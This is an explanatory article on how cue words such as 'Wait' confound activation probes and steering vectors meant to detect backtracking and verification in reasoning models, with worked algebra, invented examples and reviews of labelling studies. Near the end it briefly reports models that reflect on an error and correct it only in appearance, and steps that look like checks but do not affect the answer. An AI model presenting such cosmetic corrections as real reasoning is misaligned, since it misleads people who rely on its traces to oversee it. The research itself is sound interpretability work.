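# Lexical confounds in activation probes for backtracking and verification

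## What a backtracking probe measures and how a cue word can mislead it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In many traces, the model drops an idea and tries another, or goes back to check a step. Several research groups have looked for these moments inside the model instead of in its text. They record the numbers the model computes as it writes, fit a small classifier to them, and name the classifier after the behaviour it seems to detect, usually "backtracking" or "verification". The name may be wrong, because models tend to open such passages with a few stock words, especially "Wait", and a classifier that detects only those words will score well on most ordinary accuracy tests.

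*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) includes a short trace that shows the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tries to solve a riddle about something that has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. It first takes the riddle literally ("Maybe it's a city without residential buildings") and writes that this does not quite fit. The next sentence begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and the model goes on to reach the answer, a map. GPT-4o, which labelled each sentence of the trace, tagged the "Wait" sentence as backtracking.

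Backtracking here means retracting, revising or abandoning an earlier step or answer, whatever words the model uses. Verification means checking an earlier step or answer, whether or not anything then changes. A cue word is a word or short phrase that often opens either one, such as "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or "let me double-check". The sentence about displaying cities contains both a cue word and a change of approach, so a classifier that responds to it could be detecting either.

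### Tokens, activations and probes

Language models process text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. At each token, every layer of the network reads a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds its own contribution to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $h$ below. The sum starts as a vector representing the token and ends as the vector the model uses to predict the next token. In between, it mixes information about the words so far with whatever the model has computed from them.

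A probe is a second, much smaller classifier that takes activations as its input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a map from a trained model's intermediate representations to some property of interest. For backtracking the property is a yes or no, and the common choice is a logistic probe:

$$P(\text{backtracking} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by the corresponding weight in a vector $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels on a set of sentences. Since $w$ is a vector, one can think of the probe as measuring how far an activation lies along one direction.

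A contrastive direction reaches a similar place without any training. The researcher averages the activations of examples that show the behaviour, $D_+$, averages those of a comparison set, $D_-$, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} h_j$$

The dot product $v \cdot h$ then scores any new activation $h$. Researchers also use a method called steering, in which they add $v$ to the activations while the model writes to see whether the text changes.

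Both methods pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples, and the labels are their only link to backtracking. A little algebra shows how a word gets in. Suppose, as a simplification, that a cue word adds a fixed vector $c$ to the activation, that backtracking adds a fixed vector $s$, and that the two sets of examples are otherwise alike on average. Let $r_+$ be the share of backtracking examples that come with a cue, and $r_-$ the share of comparison examples that do. The subtraction then gives

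$$v = s + (r_+ - r_-)\,c$$

With cue rates of 90% and 5%, the direction is $s + 0.85c$. If the model has no representation of backtracking, so that $s$ is zero, the researcher still gets a stable vector, $0.85c$, which separates the labelled examples well. Real activations are not so neatly additive, but the formula shows that a good comparison set needs equal cue rates on both sides, so that the second term is zero.

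A lexical confound is a word or phrasing that correlates with the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting it instead of the labelled behaviour.

### Why the next-word confound is built in

The most stubborn lexical confound involves a word that the model has not yet written. To choose its next token, a language model takes the activation after the last layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Write $u_k$ for the row of token $k$, and let $h$ now stand for the rescaled final activation. The token's raw score, or logit, is $u_k \cdot h$, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. For any two candidate words the shared divisor cancels:

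$$\log \frac{P(\text{Wait})}{P(\text{So})} = (u_{\text{Wait}} - u_{\text{So}}) \cdot h$$

The model's unembedding matrix already contains the weights for a logistic probe that detects "Wait". If the next word has to be either "Wait" or "So", setting $w = u_{\text{Wait}} - u_{\text{So}}$ and $b = 0$, where $u_{\text{Wait}}$ and $u_{\text{So}}$ are the matrix rows for those words, gives the model's own probability of "Wait" exactly. When the model is about to write "Wait" with high confidence, its final activation must score higher on the "Wait" row than on the rows for other words. So if backtracking sentences mostly open with "Wait" and other sentences mostly do not, a probe trained on the state just before the sentence can largely tell them apart by detecting that "Wait" comes next, without detecting anything about revision.

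The guarantee covers only the last layer. Earlier layers contribute to the same sum, and a prediction can form well before the last layer. A common check, the logit lens, multiplies a direction from an earlier layer by $W_U$ and lists the tokens that score highest. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, scored their backtracking direction against "wait" and "but" in this way. A high score on such words suggests that the direction may be predicting the words themselves, but a low score does not rule this out, because later layers may turn a direction into a prediction of "Wait" even when it does not align with that token's row of $W_U$.

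*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the next word can influence a direction built from labels that record only whether the model stopped. They studied answer proposals, sentences in which a model arrives at a candidate answer and could plausibly stop, in three open models of 32 billion parameters each. They read the activation at the last token of each proposal and subtracted the mean for mid-trace proposals, after which the model kept going, from the mean for final ones. The next word was a cue ("Wait", "But", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and a few others) after 52% to 62% of mid-trace proposals, depending on the model, and after fewer than 2% of final ones. Under the logit lens, the keep-going end of the resulting direction decodes to words like "However" and "But", in English or Chinese.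 For one of the models, Olmo 3 32B, the top token at the stopping end is the first piece of the tag that closes the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues then deliberately built a direction for predicting the next word. They split the proposals by whether the model gave a cue word a probability above one half, which was easy because the probabilities cluster near zero and one. Steering with this direction changed the probability of a cue word more than steering with the direction fitted to stopping, or with another fitted to the model's stated confidence in its answer, but it had little effect on the stated confidence. They take this as evidence that their confidence direction holds more than a prediction of the next word, and this kind of comparison is a reasonable way to support that claim.

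Prediction and strategy can also sit in one activation. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the state one token before "wait" in a smaller distilled model. They summed the probabilities of all spellings of the word,

$$M(x) = \sum_{y \in Y_{\text{wait}}} P(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the trace cut off just before the word, and looked for components of the activation that raise or lower this sum. Strengthening some of the components that raise it soon produced strings of repeated "wait" and nothing else, and Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these simply contribute to the word. Several components that lower it changed the course of the reasoning when strengthened, for instance by sending the model back to its initial approach. A probe trained at that position could draw on both kinds.

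Sorting sentences by the words they contain does not fully remove the confound, because the written trace does not show how likely a cue word was. Models usually sample their next token, so a state that gives "Wait" a probability of 40% will often lead to some other word. A sentence without a cue can therefore follow an activation that made one likely.

### The current word, and the place in the trace

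A probe read at the word "Wait" can take a simpler shortcut by detecting the word. The activation at that token starts as the vector for "Wait", and attention layers can copy that information to later tokens. Some set-ups combine this confound with the model's prediction of the cue. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, average activations over the start of the labelled passage and the token just before it. The two confounds need different remedies, because moving the probe one token back removes the cue from its input but places it at the state from which the model predicts the cue.

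*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether a model settles on an answer before it has reasoned, provides data on how nearby words other than "Wait" relate to read-outs. It takes read-outs from activations while the model weighs walking against driving, in text that often contains the word "walk". It sorts 110 read-outs by which of the two words occurs within 25 tokens. Where only "walk" occurred, 12 of 13 read-outs were "walk", and where only "drive" occurred, 3 of 6 were "drive". In another group, the text named both options and the model eventually answered "drive", but most read-outs in all six runs were "walk", which copying from nearby text does not predict. The paper treats this group as its strongest evidence and says that read-outs from single-word contexts cannot be interpreted individually. The samples are small, but the same sorting would be a useful check for "Wait".

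The remaining confound is that passages of backtracking may come at typical places in a trace and in a typical style, and a probe can learn those rather than any one word. In the data of Cheng and colleagues, proposals with high stated confidence came later in the trace than proposals with low confidence, by 0.27 on average on a scale where 0 is a trace's first proposal and 1 its last. When they redrew the two sets to match across four position bins, this gap shrank by 83%, while the confidence direction kept 89.2% of its power to shift the probability of a cue word. Position therefore differed between the original sets but accounted for little of the direction's effect. Style varies too. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through the training of open models. In one of them, OLMo-3, the average length of a sentence opening with "wait" fell from 11.8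 words to 6.1 during reinforcement learning. A probe that responds to short, conversational sentences would look like a backtracking probe on such text.

### Four cases

A sentence in a trace can contain a cue word, backtracking, both, or neither. Two idealised probes help to compare these four cases. A cue reader responds only when a cue word is present or about to appear, while a strategy reader responds only when the model revises an earlier step or answer.

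| Case | Example | Cue reader's score | Strategy reader's score | Score of a probe that reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue with backtracking | "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" | High | High | Highest |
| Cue without backtracking | "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations" | High | Low | In between |
| Backtracking without a cue | "That count includes one edge twice; it should be eleven" (invented) | Low | High | In between |
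| Neither | "Rivers are defined by flowing water" | Low | Low | Lowest |

The two idealised probes give the same output on the first and last rows, which hold most of the sentences in ordinary data, and different outputs on the middle two. If a probe responds to both the word and the behaviour, the middle rows also show how much it responds to each. If its score is roughly $b + a$ for a cue alone, $b + d$ for backtracking alone and $b$ for neither, subtracting $b$ from the first two scores gives its weight on the word, $a$, and its weight on the behaviour, $d$. A report that a probe "responds to backtracking without a cue" shows that $d$ is above zero but does not determine $a$.

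The example of a cue without backtracking comes from a trace in Troitskii and colleagues, in which the model has to find three primes that sum to 100. It has an answer that uses 2, checks whether three odd primes could also work, and sees that their sum would be odd. It keeps 2, 19 and 79, so this is verification rather than backtracking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds the same word, "wait", used for both. Occurrences before the probability of the answer jumps typically extend or reconsider the reasoning, while those after the jump typically double-check or summarise a result the model already has. Kou and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. For OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, it appeared in 73.7% of the cases with an inserted error and in 25.4% of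 the cases with no inserted error to revise.

Backtracking without a cue word is harder to find, because most methods start by searching for cue words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this problem by studying models that carry out their intermediate steps without writing them down. It counts a reversal when one option leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different option later leads for at least three, and the model ends on the later one. By this measure, 32% of instances backtracked. This shows that models can backtrack without a cue word, but it does not estimate how often a model that writes a trace revises a step silently.

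Some studies define backtracking by cue words, which leaves the middle rows empty. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts an attempt at a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if its text contains any of thirteen phrases, among them "Wait", "Actually", "Hmm" and "I made a mistake". This put 1,584 of 4,550 attempts in the backtracking group. The rule is a serviceable way to sort long texts quickly, but a search for the thirteen phrases would match its labels perfectly, so a probe's agreement with them can't show that the probe detects more than cue words. The length of the list also matters, because a sentence with no cue from a two-word list may contain one from a list of thirteen.

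### An invented example with 1,000 sentences

This example uses invented numbers to show how far an ordinary score can mislead. An annotator labels 1,000 sentences. The model backtracks in 200 of them, and 180 of those contain a cue word. Of the other 800 sentences, 40 contain a cue word. One detector flags every sentence with a cue word and no others. A second detector flags 90% of backtracking sentences and 5% of the rest, whether or not they contain a cue word.

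| Case | Sentences | Flagged by the cue detector | Flagged by the strategy detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue with backtracking | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Cue without backtracking | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Backtracking without a cue | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither | 760 | 0 | 38 |

The cue detector correctly labels 180 of the 200 backtracking sentences and 760 of the 800 others, so its accuracy is 94%. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common (a detector that flagged nothing would score 80% here), so researchers often prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two labels. The cue detector's success rates are 90% and 95%, which average to 92.5%. The strategy detector also catches 180 of the 200 backtracking sentences and raises 40 false alarms, so it has the same accuracy and balanced accuracy. Precision, recall and every other score that depends only on the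 overall counts of right and wrong flags are also the same.

On the 780 sentences without a cue, the cue detector flags nothing. It misses all 20 cases of backtracking and correctly rejects the other 760, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. The strategy detector's balanced accuracy stays at 92.5%. The cue detector's plain accuracy rises to 97.4% on these sentences, so a researcher who restricted the test set but reported plain accuracy instead of balanced accuracy would see an improvement.

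That comparison rests on 20 sentences. With 18 hits out of 20, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Backtracking can be much rarer in real traces. It made up fewer than 2% of sentences in the traces that Ward and colleagues labelled. At 2%, with the other invented rates unchanged, 1,000 sentences would contain two cases of cue-free backtracking, so finding a hundred would require labelling about 50,000 sentences. Of those 1,000 sentences, the cue detector would flag 67, of which 18 would be backtracking, and its accuracy would still be about 95%.

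### Who needs to know

Finding "Wait" in a trace takes only a text search. An activation probe is useful when the text doesn't show whether the model backtracked, such as when it revises silently or writes "Wait" without changing anything. A probe that only detects the cue word fails in both cases.

Researchers who want to know whether a given kind of training makes models reconsider more often could be misled by a probe that detects only a cue word, because it would measure a change in vocabulary. Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning to base models which did not use "wait". Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed almost absent. Their counts do not show whether those models backtrack in other words, and they note that a model can reflect without writing "wait".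 A probe that detects only that word would give a count near zero either way. Better labels do not necessarily solve the problem. In a blind audit of 60 sentences, the rate of revision rose over training from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the human consensus, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one of two language-model judges.

A probe's errors matter more in monitoring, because people who supervise a model may act on the reading. How strongly the word "wait" indicates an error changes during training. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the openings with an inserted error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. Kou and colleagues advise recalibrating such markers on the checkpoint in use, and a probe that reads the marker from activations needs the same recalibration.

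## How closely cue words track backtracking in reasoning traces

Researchers get the labels for training a backtracking probe from a keyword search, a second language model acting as a judge, or human readers. If the labels mostly track the word "Wait", the probe will too, and testing it on more labels of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

### Keyword labels

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts an output as self-reflection if it contains any of 17 terms, such as "wait", "recheck" or "evaluate again". In DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the detected instances, so using the full list was nearly the same as searching for "wait" alone.

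*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace into steps at the blank lines and labels a step as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". It then builds a contrastive direction from activations at the first token of each step, which the paper treats as the point where the model decides whether to reflect. When a step opens with "Wait", though, its first token is the cue word, so the cue both determines the label and affects the activations used to build the direction.

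Yan and colleagues report checking their labels with a language-model judge. They also found that the model's next-token predictions were less certain in the step before a reflection. The average entropy of these predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible tokens, was 0.734 before reflection steps and 0.599 before other steps. The difference is modest (0.38 standard deviations) but comes from 50,456 pairs of steps, so the keywords do track something about uncertainty. This result does not show whether the model then revised anything.

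Other papers draw stronger conclusions from such counts. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) compares a model trained to recover from mistakes with a baseline on competition mathematics problems. The trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 60 and 29 for the baseline. The paper takes this as a sign that the trained model can recover from errors, but a model that had learned only the phrases could produce the same counts. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a whole response as reflective if it contains "wait", "verify" or a similar expression anywhere. This is enough for a rough comparison of two models, but it can't show where a revision occurs.

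### Judges and human readers

Researchers who use a language model to judge backtracking often name cue words in its instructions, even though the model could recognise a revision in any wording. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how useful the traces of 12 reasoning models are to weaker models, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to count backtracking steps. The first sign in their rubric for mathematics is a list of "explicit revision keywords": "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Going back", "Backtrack" and "Alternatively". The other signs concern content, such as an abrupt change of method or a correction to an earlier calculation. The label is therefore partly lexical by construction, because a step can receive it for its opening word.

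The same rubric excludes minor arithmetic corrections. A judge that followed it closely might label a "But" that revises nothing as backtracking and reject "That count includes one edge twice; it should be eleven". Both errors strengthen the link between the label and the cue word.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the same judge model a different prompt. Its examples include "Wait," and "Actually," for backtracking, and "Hmm" and "But wait" for reconsidering. They also told the judge to flag only genuine changes of course, which should help. Even so, the judge's choice between the two labels may depend on whether the model wrote "Wait" or "But wait".

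Roytburg and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 60 traces. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its own usual rates. A value of zero means chance agreement, and one means perfect agreement.

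| Problems | Traces | Kappa, any backtracking in the trace | Kappa, exact number of backtracking steps | Rank correlation of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 30 | 0.745 | 0.267 | 0.857 |
| Graduate-level science | 15 | 0.800 | 0.552 | 0.916 |
| Law-school logic | 15 | 0.623 | 0.145 | 0.717 |
| All | 60 | 0.712 | 0.234 | 0.717 |

The judge and the annotators mostly agree on whether a trace contains backtracking and on which traces contain more of it, but they seldom agree on the exact number. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since seven against eight counts as a miss, and the annotators themselves weren't sure whether four suggested approaches in a row make four backtracks, one or none. The labels work well for ranking models, which is what Roytburg and colleagues wanted, and a majority vote of three Gemini judges put the 12 models in almost the same order.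 None of these figures measures how well the labels identify which step is the backtrack, which is the information a probe requires.

High agreement with humans would not settle the matter either. In the invented example of 1,000 sentences, the cue detector agreed with the annotator on 94%. Chance alone would give 66.8%, so its kappa is 0.82, although it responds to nothing but words. Its flags would still be worse training labels than the annotator's. Under the earlier simplification, in which backtracking adds a vector $s$ and a cue word adds a vector $c$, the annotator's labels give the direction $s + 0.85c$. The detector's flags give

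$$v = \left(\frac{180}{220} - \frac{20}{780}\right)s + c \approx 0.79\,s + c$$

The weight on the word, relative to the weight on the behaviour, rises from 0.85 to about 1.26.

A judge's mistakes matter most when they are systematic, because they then turn a contrastive direction towards whatever causes them. Random mistakes shorten the direction but, on average, don't turn it. For example, the judge in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies the causal role of written reasoning and has its own set of categories, matched human labels on 73.9% of 234 cases. Its errors were lopsided, with humans moving 86 cases from one category to another and only 13 the opposite way. A probe reached 78.1% accuracy against the judge's labels, and the paper attributes an 11-point shortfall from that figure to the disagreement between judge and humans. Kou and colleagues' audit suggests a similar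 risk for backtracking, since one judge's trend ran opposite to the human one.

Verification is no easier to label. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), humans and a language model labelled 99 traces about moral dilemmas. Kappa was 0.65 for whether a trace contained any verification and 0.58 for whether the verification was strong or weak.

### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

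*Oops, Wait* classifies uses of "wait" without asking anyone to interpret them. The researchers cut each trace at successive points, prompt the model to answer from what it has written so far, and record the probability of the correct answer. This probability tends to rise suddenly rather than gradually. They place the jump where the average of the next four readings exceeds the average of the previous four by the most. They label any "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and any after it a "recall".

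The researchers compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base: a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. On solved problems, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits" as the distilled R1 model, but a similar number of recall "waits". The researchers also measured the largest rise in answer probability within 384 tokens of each rethink "wait". In s1.1, most of these rises were below 40 percentage points, and only 1.6% were close to 100. A rethink "wait" in the distilled R1 model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points. The word is therefore a much weaker sign of progress in s1.1 than in the distilled R1 model, and the same would be true of a probe that detects the word.

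The split between rethinks and recalls depends on timing, not content, so it only approximates the difference between backtracking and verification. An early "Wait, that's interesting. So ..." counts as a rethink even though it builds on the current line of thought, while a late "wait" that corrects a mistake counts as a recall. The method also requires a trace that reaches the right answer, so it excludes revisions in failed attempts.

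The distilled R1 model and s1.1 both gave "Wait" a higher average probability at the start of a new paragraph in traces that ended in a wrong answer than in traces that ended in a right one. The averages were 25.75% and 15.40% for the distilled R1 model, and 10.5% and 8.2% for s1.1. Hard problems probably explain part of this difference, since they lead to both more "waits" and more errors, and the researchers treat their findings as correlations. They also stopped the models from generating the words most associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the distilled R1 model but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% in s1.1. The blocked sets included "If" and "In" as well as "Wait", so the test does not isolate the effect of "Wait".

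In correct traces, the distilled R1 model's average probability for "Wait" was 15.4% after a blank line, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. Comparison activations drawn from arbitrary tokens would therefore differ from those at "Wait" in paragraph position as well as in wording.

### Whether an "aha" step affects the answer

An "aha moment" is a passage in which a model seems to stop and check or rethink its solution, often after "Wait". Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested whether the final answer depends on such steps. They cut the trace after a step $s$, append "The final result is", and read off the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives after its full trace. They repeat this with small random changes to the numbers in the step, which gives an altered step $s'$. They make the comparison once with the earlier steps $C$ intact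 and once with altered numbers in those steps too, written $C'$. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

The second comparison is for steps like checks. Spoiling a check that follows a complete solution will barely change the answer, but an intact check may correct a damaged solution. Suppose that spoiling a check lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.95 in the first comparison and from 0.70 to 0.20 in the second. Its score is then 0.255, nearly all of it from the second comparison. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little effect decorative, using a cut-off of 0.005 in their main counts.

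They scored eleven models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that about 12% of self-verification steps scored below 0.005 in a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% in a Nemotron model. In one example, the model writes out a correct check, but after the researchers alter the preceding numbers, it gives the wrong answer despite the check.

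These results show that a step can look like verification and leave the answer unaffected. The model may still have carried out the check, because a real check that confirms a result may also change nothing. A score above 0.005 does not mean that a step matters much. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on competition problems, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. The score adds information that keywords and judges don't provide, but it measures influence on the answer, so it can't replace a label for backtracking or verification.

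### Shifts in a probe's estimate of the answer

Boppana and colleagues looked for a change inside the model at such moments. They trained a probe to predict which of four multiple-choice options the model would finally choose, using a learned weighting of the activations up to each point in the trace. On general-knowledge questions, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS 120B traces were highly confident throughout, meaning the probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The table gives the number of moments the judge flagged per 1,000 steps.

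| Type of moment | DeepSeek-R1, confident | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisation | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's estimate. The rates support a weaker claim, since confident traces still contain about half as many of these moments per step as other traces. The difference is useful evidence that the flagged moments are associated with uncertainty and are not purely habitual. However, the judge's prompt listed cue words, so the table would look much the same if models only wrote "Wait" less often when they were sure.

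Boppana and colleagues also ran a tighter test, checking whether flagged moments fall close to a shift in the estimate. They defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading option between consecutive steps, and searched windows of ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on the general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one. The pattern did not hold on harder science questions, the order of events differed for GPT-OSS, and changing the window or threshold changed the results substantially. They conclude that there is no consistent local relationship.

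Two of their examples show why an average might be unstable. On a question about Python 3, the probe predicts the answer that fits Python 2 until step 38, when the model notes the difference between the versions and both the text and the probe's estimate change. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model goes through all four options three times, while the probe keeps predicting the same one with high confidence. Backtracking on an intermediate calculation could also leave the estimate unchanged, because the probe predicts only the final choice.

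### Reversals without words

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies backtracking without using words in either the trace or the label. Its subject is Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Training varied the number of passes, so the output layers can turn the state after any pass into a proper prediction. The researchers ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions, with the options in 25 random orders, and recorded the probability of each option after every pass.

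Under the study's three-step rule, a reversal counts only if the old leading option and the new one each stay in the lead for at least three passes. The 32% backtracking rate applies to questions whose wrong options were all plausible. In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. For instance, when asked what starfish are, the model first settles on "fish" and then switches to "echinoderm".

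Cue words cannot create or hide a reversal under this definition, and anyone can recompute the label from the recorded probabilities. The definition also separates backtracking from success, since only 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer.

The definition requires an option to lead but sets no minimum margin. The probabilities are nearly equal in the early passes, so a lead of 27% to 25% held for three passes would count as a position that the model later abandoned. The definition also misses shorter reversals, verification that confirms the leading option, and any revision that leaves that option in place, such as a corrected intermediate step. The 32% figure comes from one small model on a purpose-built set of questions.

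### What natural traces supply

Most sentences contain neither a cue word nor backtracking, but many contain a cue word without backtracking. Yan and colleagues' search flagged about a third of the steps that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model wrote on grade-school mathematics, where it answered 90% of the questions correctly. Ward and colleagues labeled fewer than 2% of sentences as backtracking. The problems and units differ, but the gap suggests that most flagged steps contain no backtracking. On the moral dilemmas, 94.8% of the QwQ-32B traces that contained verification showed only shallow reconsideration and 1.2% showed self-correction, though the self-correction figure for Claude was 21.2%. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through traces, reports that models sometimes reflect on an error and then refuse to correct it or correct it only in appearance, and that self-reflection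 removes very little of the error overall.

Backtracking with a cue word is easy to detect but rare. At DeepSeek-R1's rate of one to three flagged backtracks per 1,000 steps, collecting 1,000 examples would require at least 300,000 steps of text, although harder questions should produce backtracks more often.

Examples of backtracking without a cue word are scarce, and no study here reports how often it occurs in written traces. Judges with a cue list in their prompt are likely to undercount it. In Cheng and colleagues' data, no cue word followed 38% to 48% of the answer proposals that a model continued past, but continuing past an answer does not by itself count as backtracking. A researcher could ask readers to label sentences that the keyword search did not flag, with the surrounding cue words blanked out so that readers judge only the content. Researchers could also apply the three-step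 rule to a probe's running estimate of the answer, like those Boppana and colleagues recorded. This would detect changes of answer in any wording, but a human reader would still need to identify corrected sums and abandoned sub-steps.

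## Contrasts that hold the surrounding words fixed

A contrastive direction contains whatever differs on average between two sets of examples, so the comparison set matters as much as the labels. Suppose, again as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of four parts: the current word $w$, the prediction of the next word $n$, the place in the trace $p$, and the behaviour $s$. Subtracting the average of the comparison set from the average of the backtracking set then gives

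$$v = \Delta w + \Delta n + \Delta p + \Delta s$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets in that part. A researcher who wants only $\Delta s$ has to choose comparison examples that make the other three terms vanish. Published studies differ a good deal in which terms they remove.

### Comparison with whole traces

Venhoff and colleagues generated traces for 500 tasks with distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, then used GPT-4o to split each trace into passages and assign each passage one of six labels. Their prompt defined backtracking as a decision by the model to change its approach, and it listed no cue words. The resulting labels are a better starting point than a keyword list, although GPT-4o could still have relied on "Wait" to choose them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o produced both false positives and false negatives.

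For each labelled passage, the researchers averaged the activations at the token just before it and at up to ten of the passage's own tokens, to cover both the point where the model decides to change course and the change itself. They then subtracted the mean over the full dataset from the mean over all backtracking passages.

The full dataset includes the backtracking passages, but this does little harm. Let $B$ be the mean activation in backtracking passages, $O$ the mean everywhere else, and $f$ the share of tokens that belong to backtracking. Then

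$$B - \big[fB + (1-f)\,O\big] = (1-f)(B - O)$$

so the vector becomes slightly shorter and keeps its direction. The larger problem is that $O$ covers every position in a trace, including the middle of sentences and calculations, while $B$ covers only the opening of passages. Sentence breaks, capital letters and cue words are all more common in $B$, which leaves $\Delta w$ and $\Delta n$ well away from zero.

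In the riddle sentence "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", the cue is "Wait". The average includes both the state before the sentence, from which the model predicts "Wait", and the state at "Wait" itself. Each has a weight of only one tenth in a ten-token average, but the signal from "Wait" remains over hundreds of examples because the word recurs. The other words vary between backtracking sentences, so their effects largely cancel out.

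Venhoff and colleagues checked whether their vector matched individual words. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the vector and every row of the model's input and output matrices, and kept the highest value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first layers showed high similarity to input rows, so they avoided those layers. This check would detect a direction that copies one word but could miss a mixture of words. A direction made only of 16 perpendicular word vectors in equal parts has a cosine similarity of just $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with each of them.

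Their method of choosing a layer may even favour the next-word confound. They estimated how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token distribution, and selected the layer with the largest effect, excluding early layers. A vector that makes "Wait" more likely would score well on this measure. When they steered the models on 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text labelled as backtracking and subtracting it reduced that share. The vector therefore affects something GPT-4o labels as backtracking, which could include the cue word.

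### The same token without "wait" after it

*From Emergence to Control* takes the activation at the token just before each "wait", usually a full stop, a closing bracket or a word such as "But". It compares these activations with a token-matched baseline. The baseline uses tokens of the same form after which the model wrote no reflection for at least 100 tokens. This compares full stops with full stops, so $\Delta w$ is close to zero, which removes one of the confounds in Venhoff and colleagues' average.

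Every example in one set comes just before "wait", and no example in the other does, so the contrast between the sets includes the full next-word difference, $\Delta n$. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that any remaining difference must come from the model's decision to reflect.

The 100-token rule may also make the two sets differ in their position in the trace. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains "wait" at tokens 300, 400, 500 and 600. Every token from 200 to 599 then has a "wait" within the next 100 tokens, so the comparison examples can come only from the first 199 tokens and from token 600 onwards, where the model is setting up the problem or writing out its solution. All the "wait" examples come from the middle. A direction could separate the sets by detecting that the model is in the middle of its deliberation. The rule also discards the most informative comparisons, which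 are full stops in the same stretch of deliberation that precede some other word. Matching the two sets by position, as Cheng and colleagues did for answer proposals, would reduce this problem.

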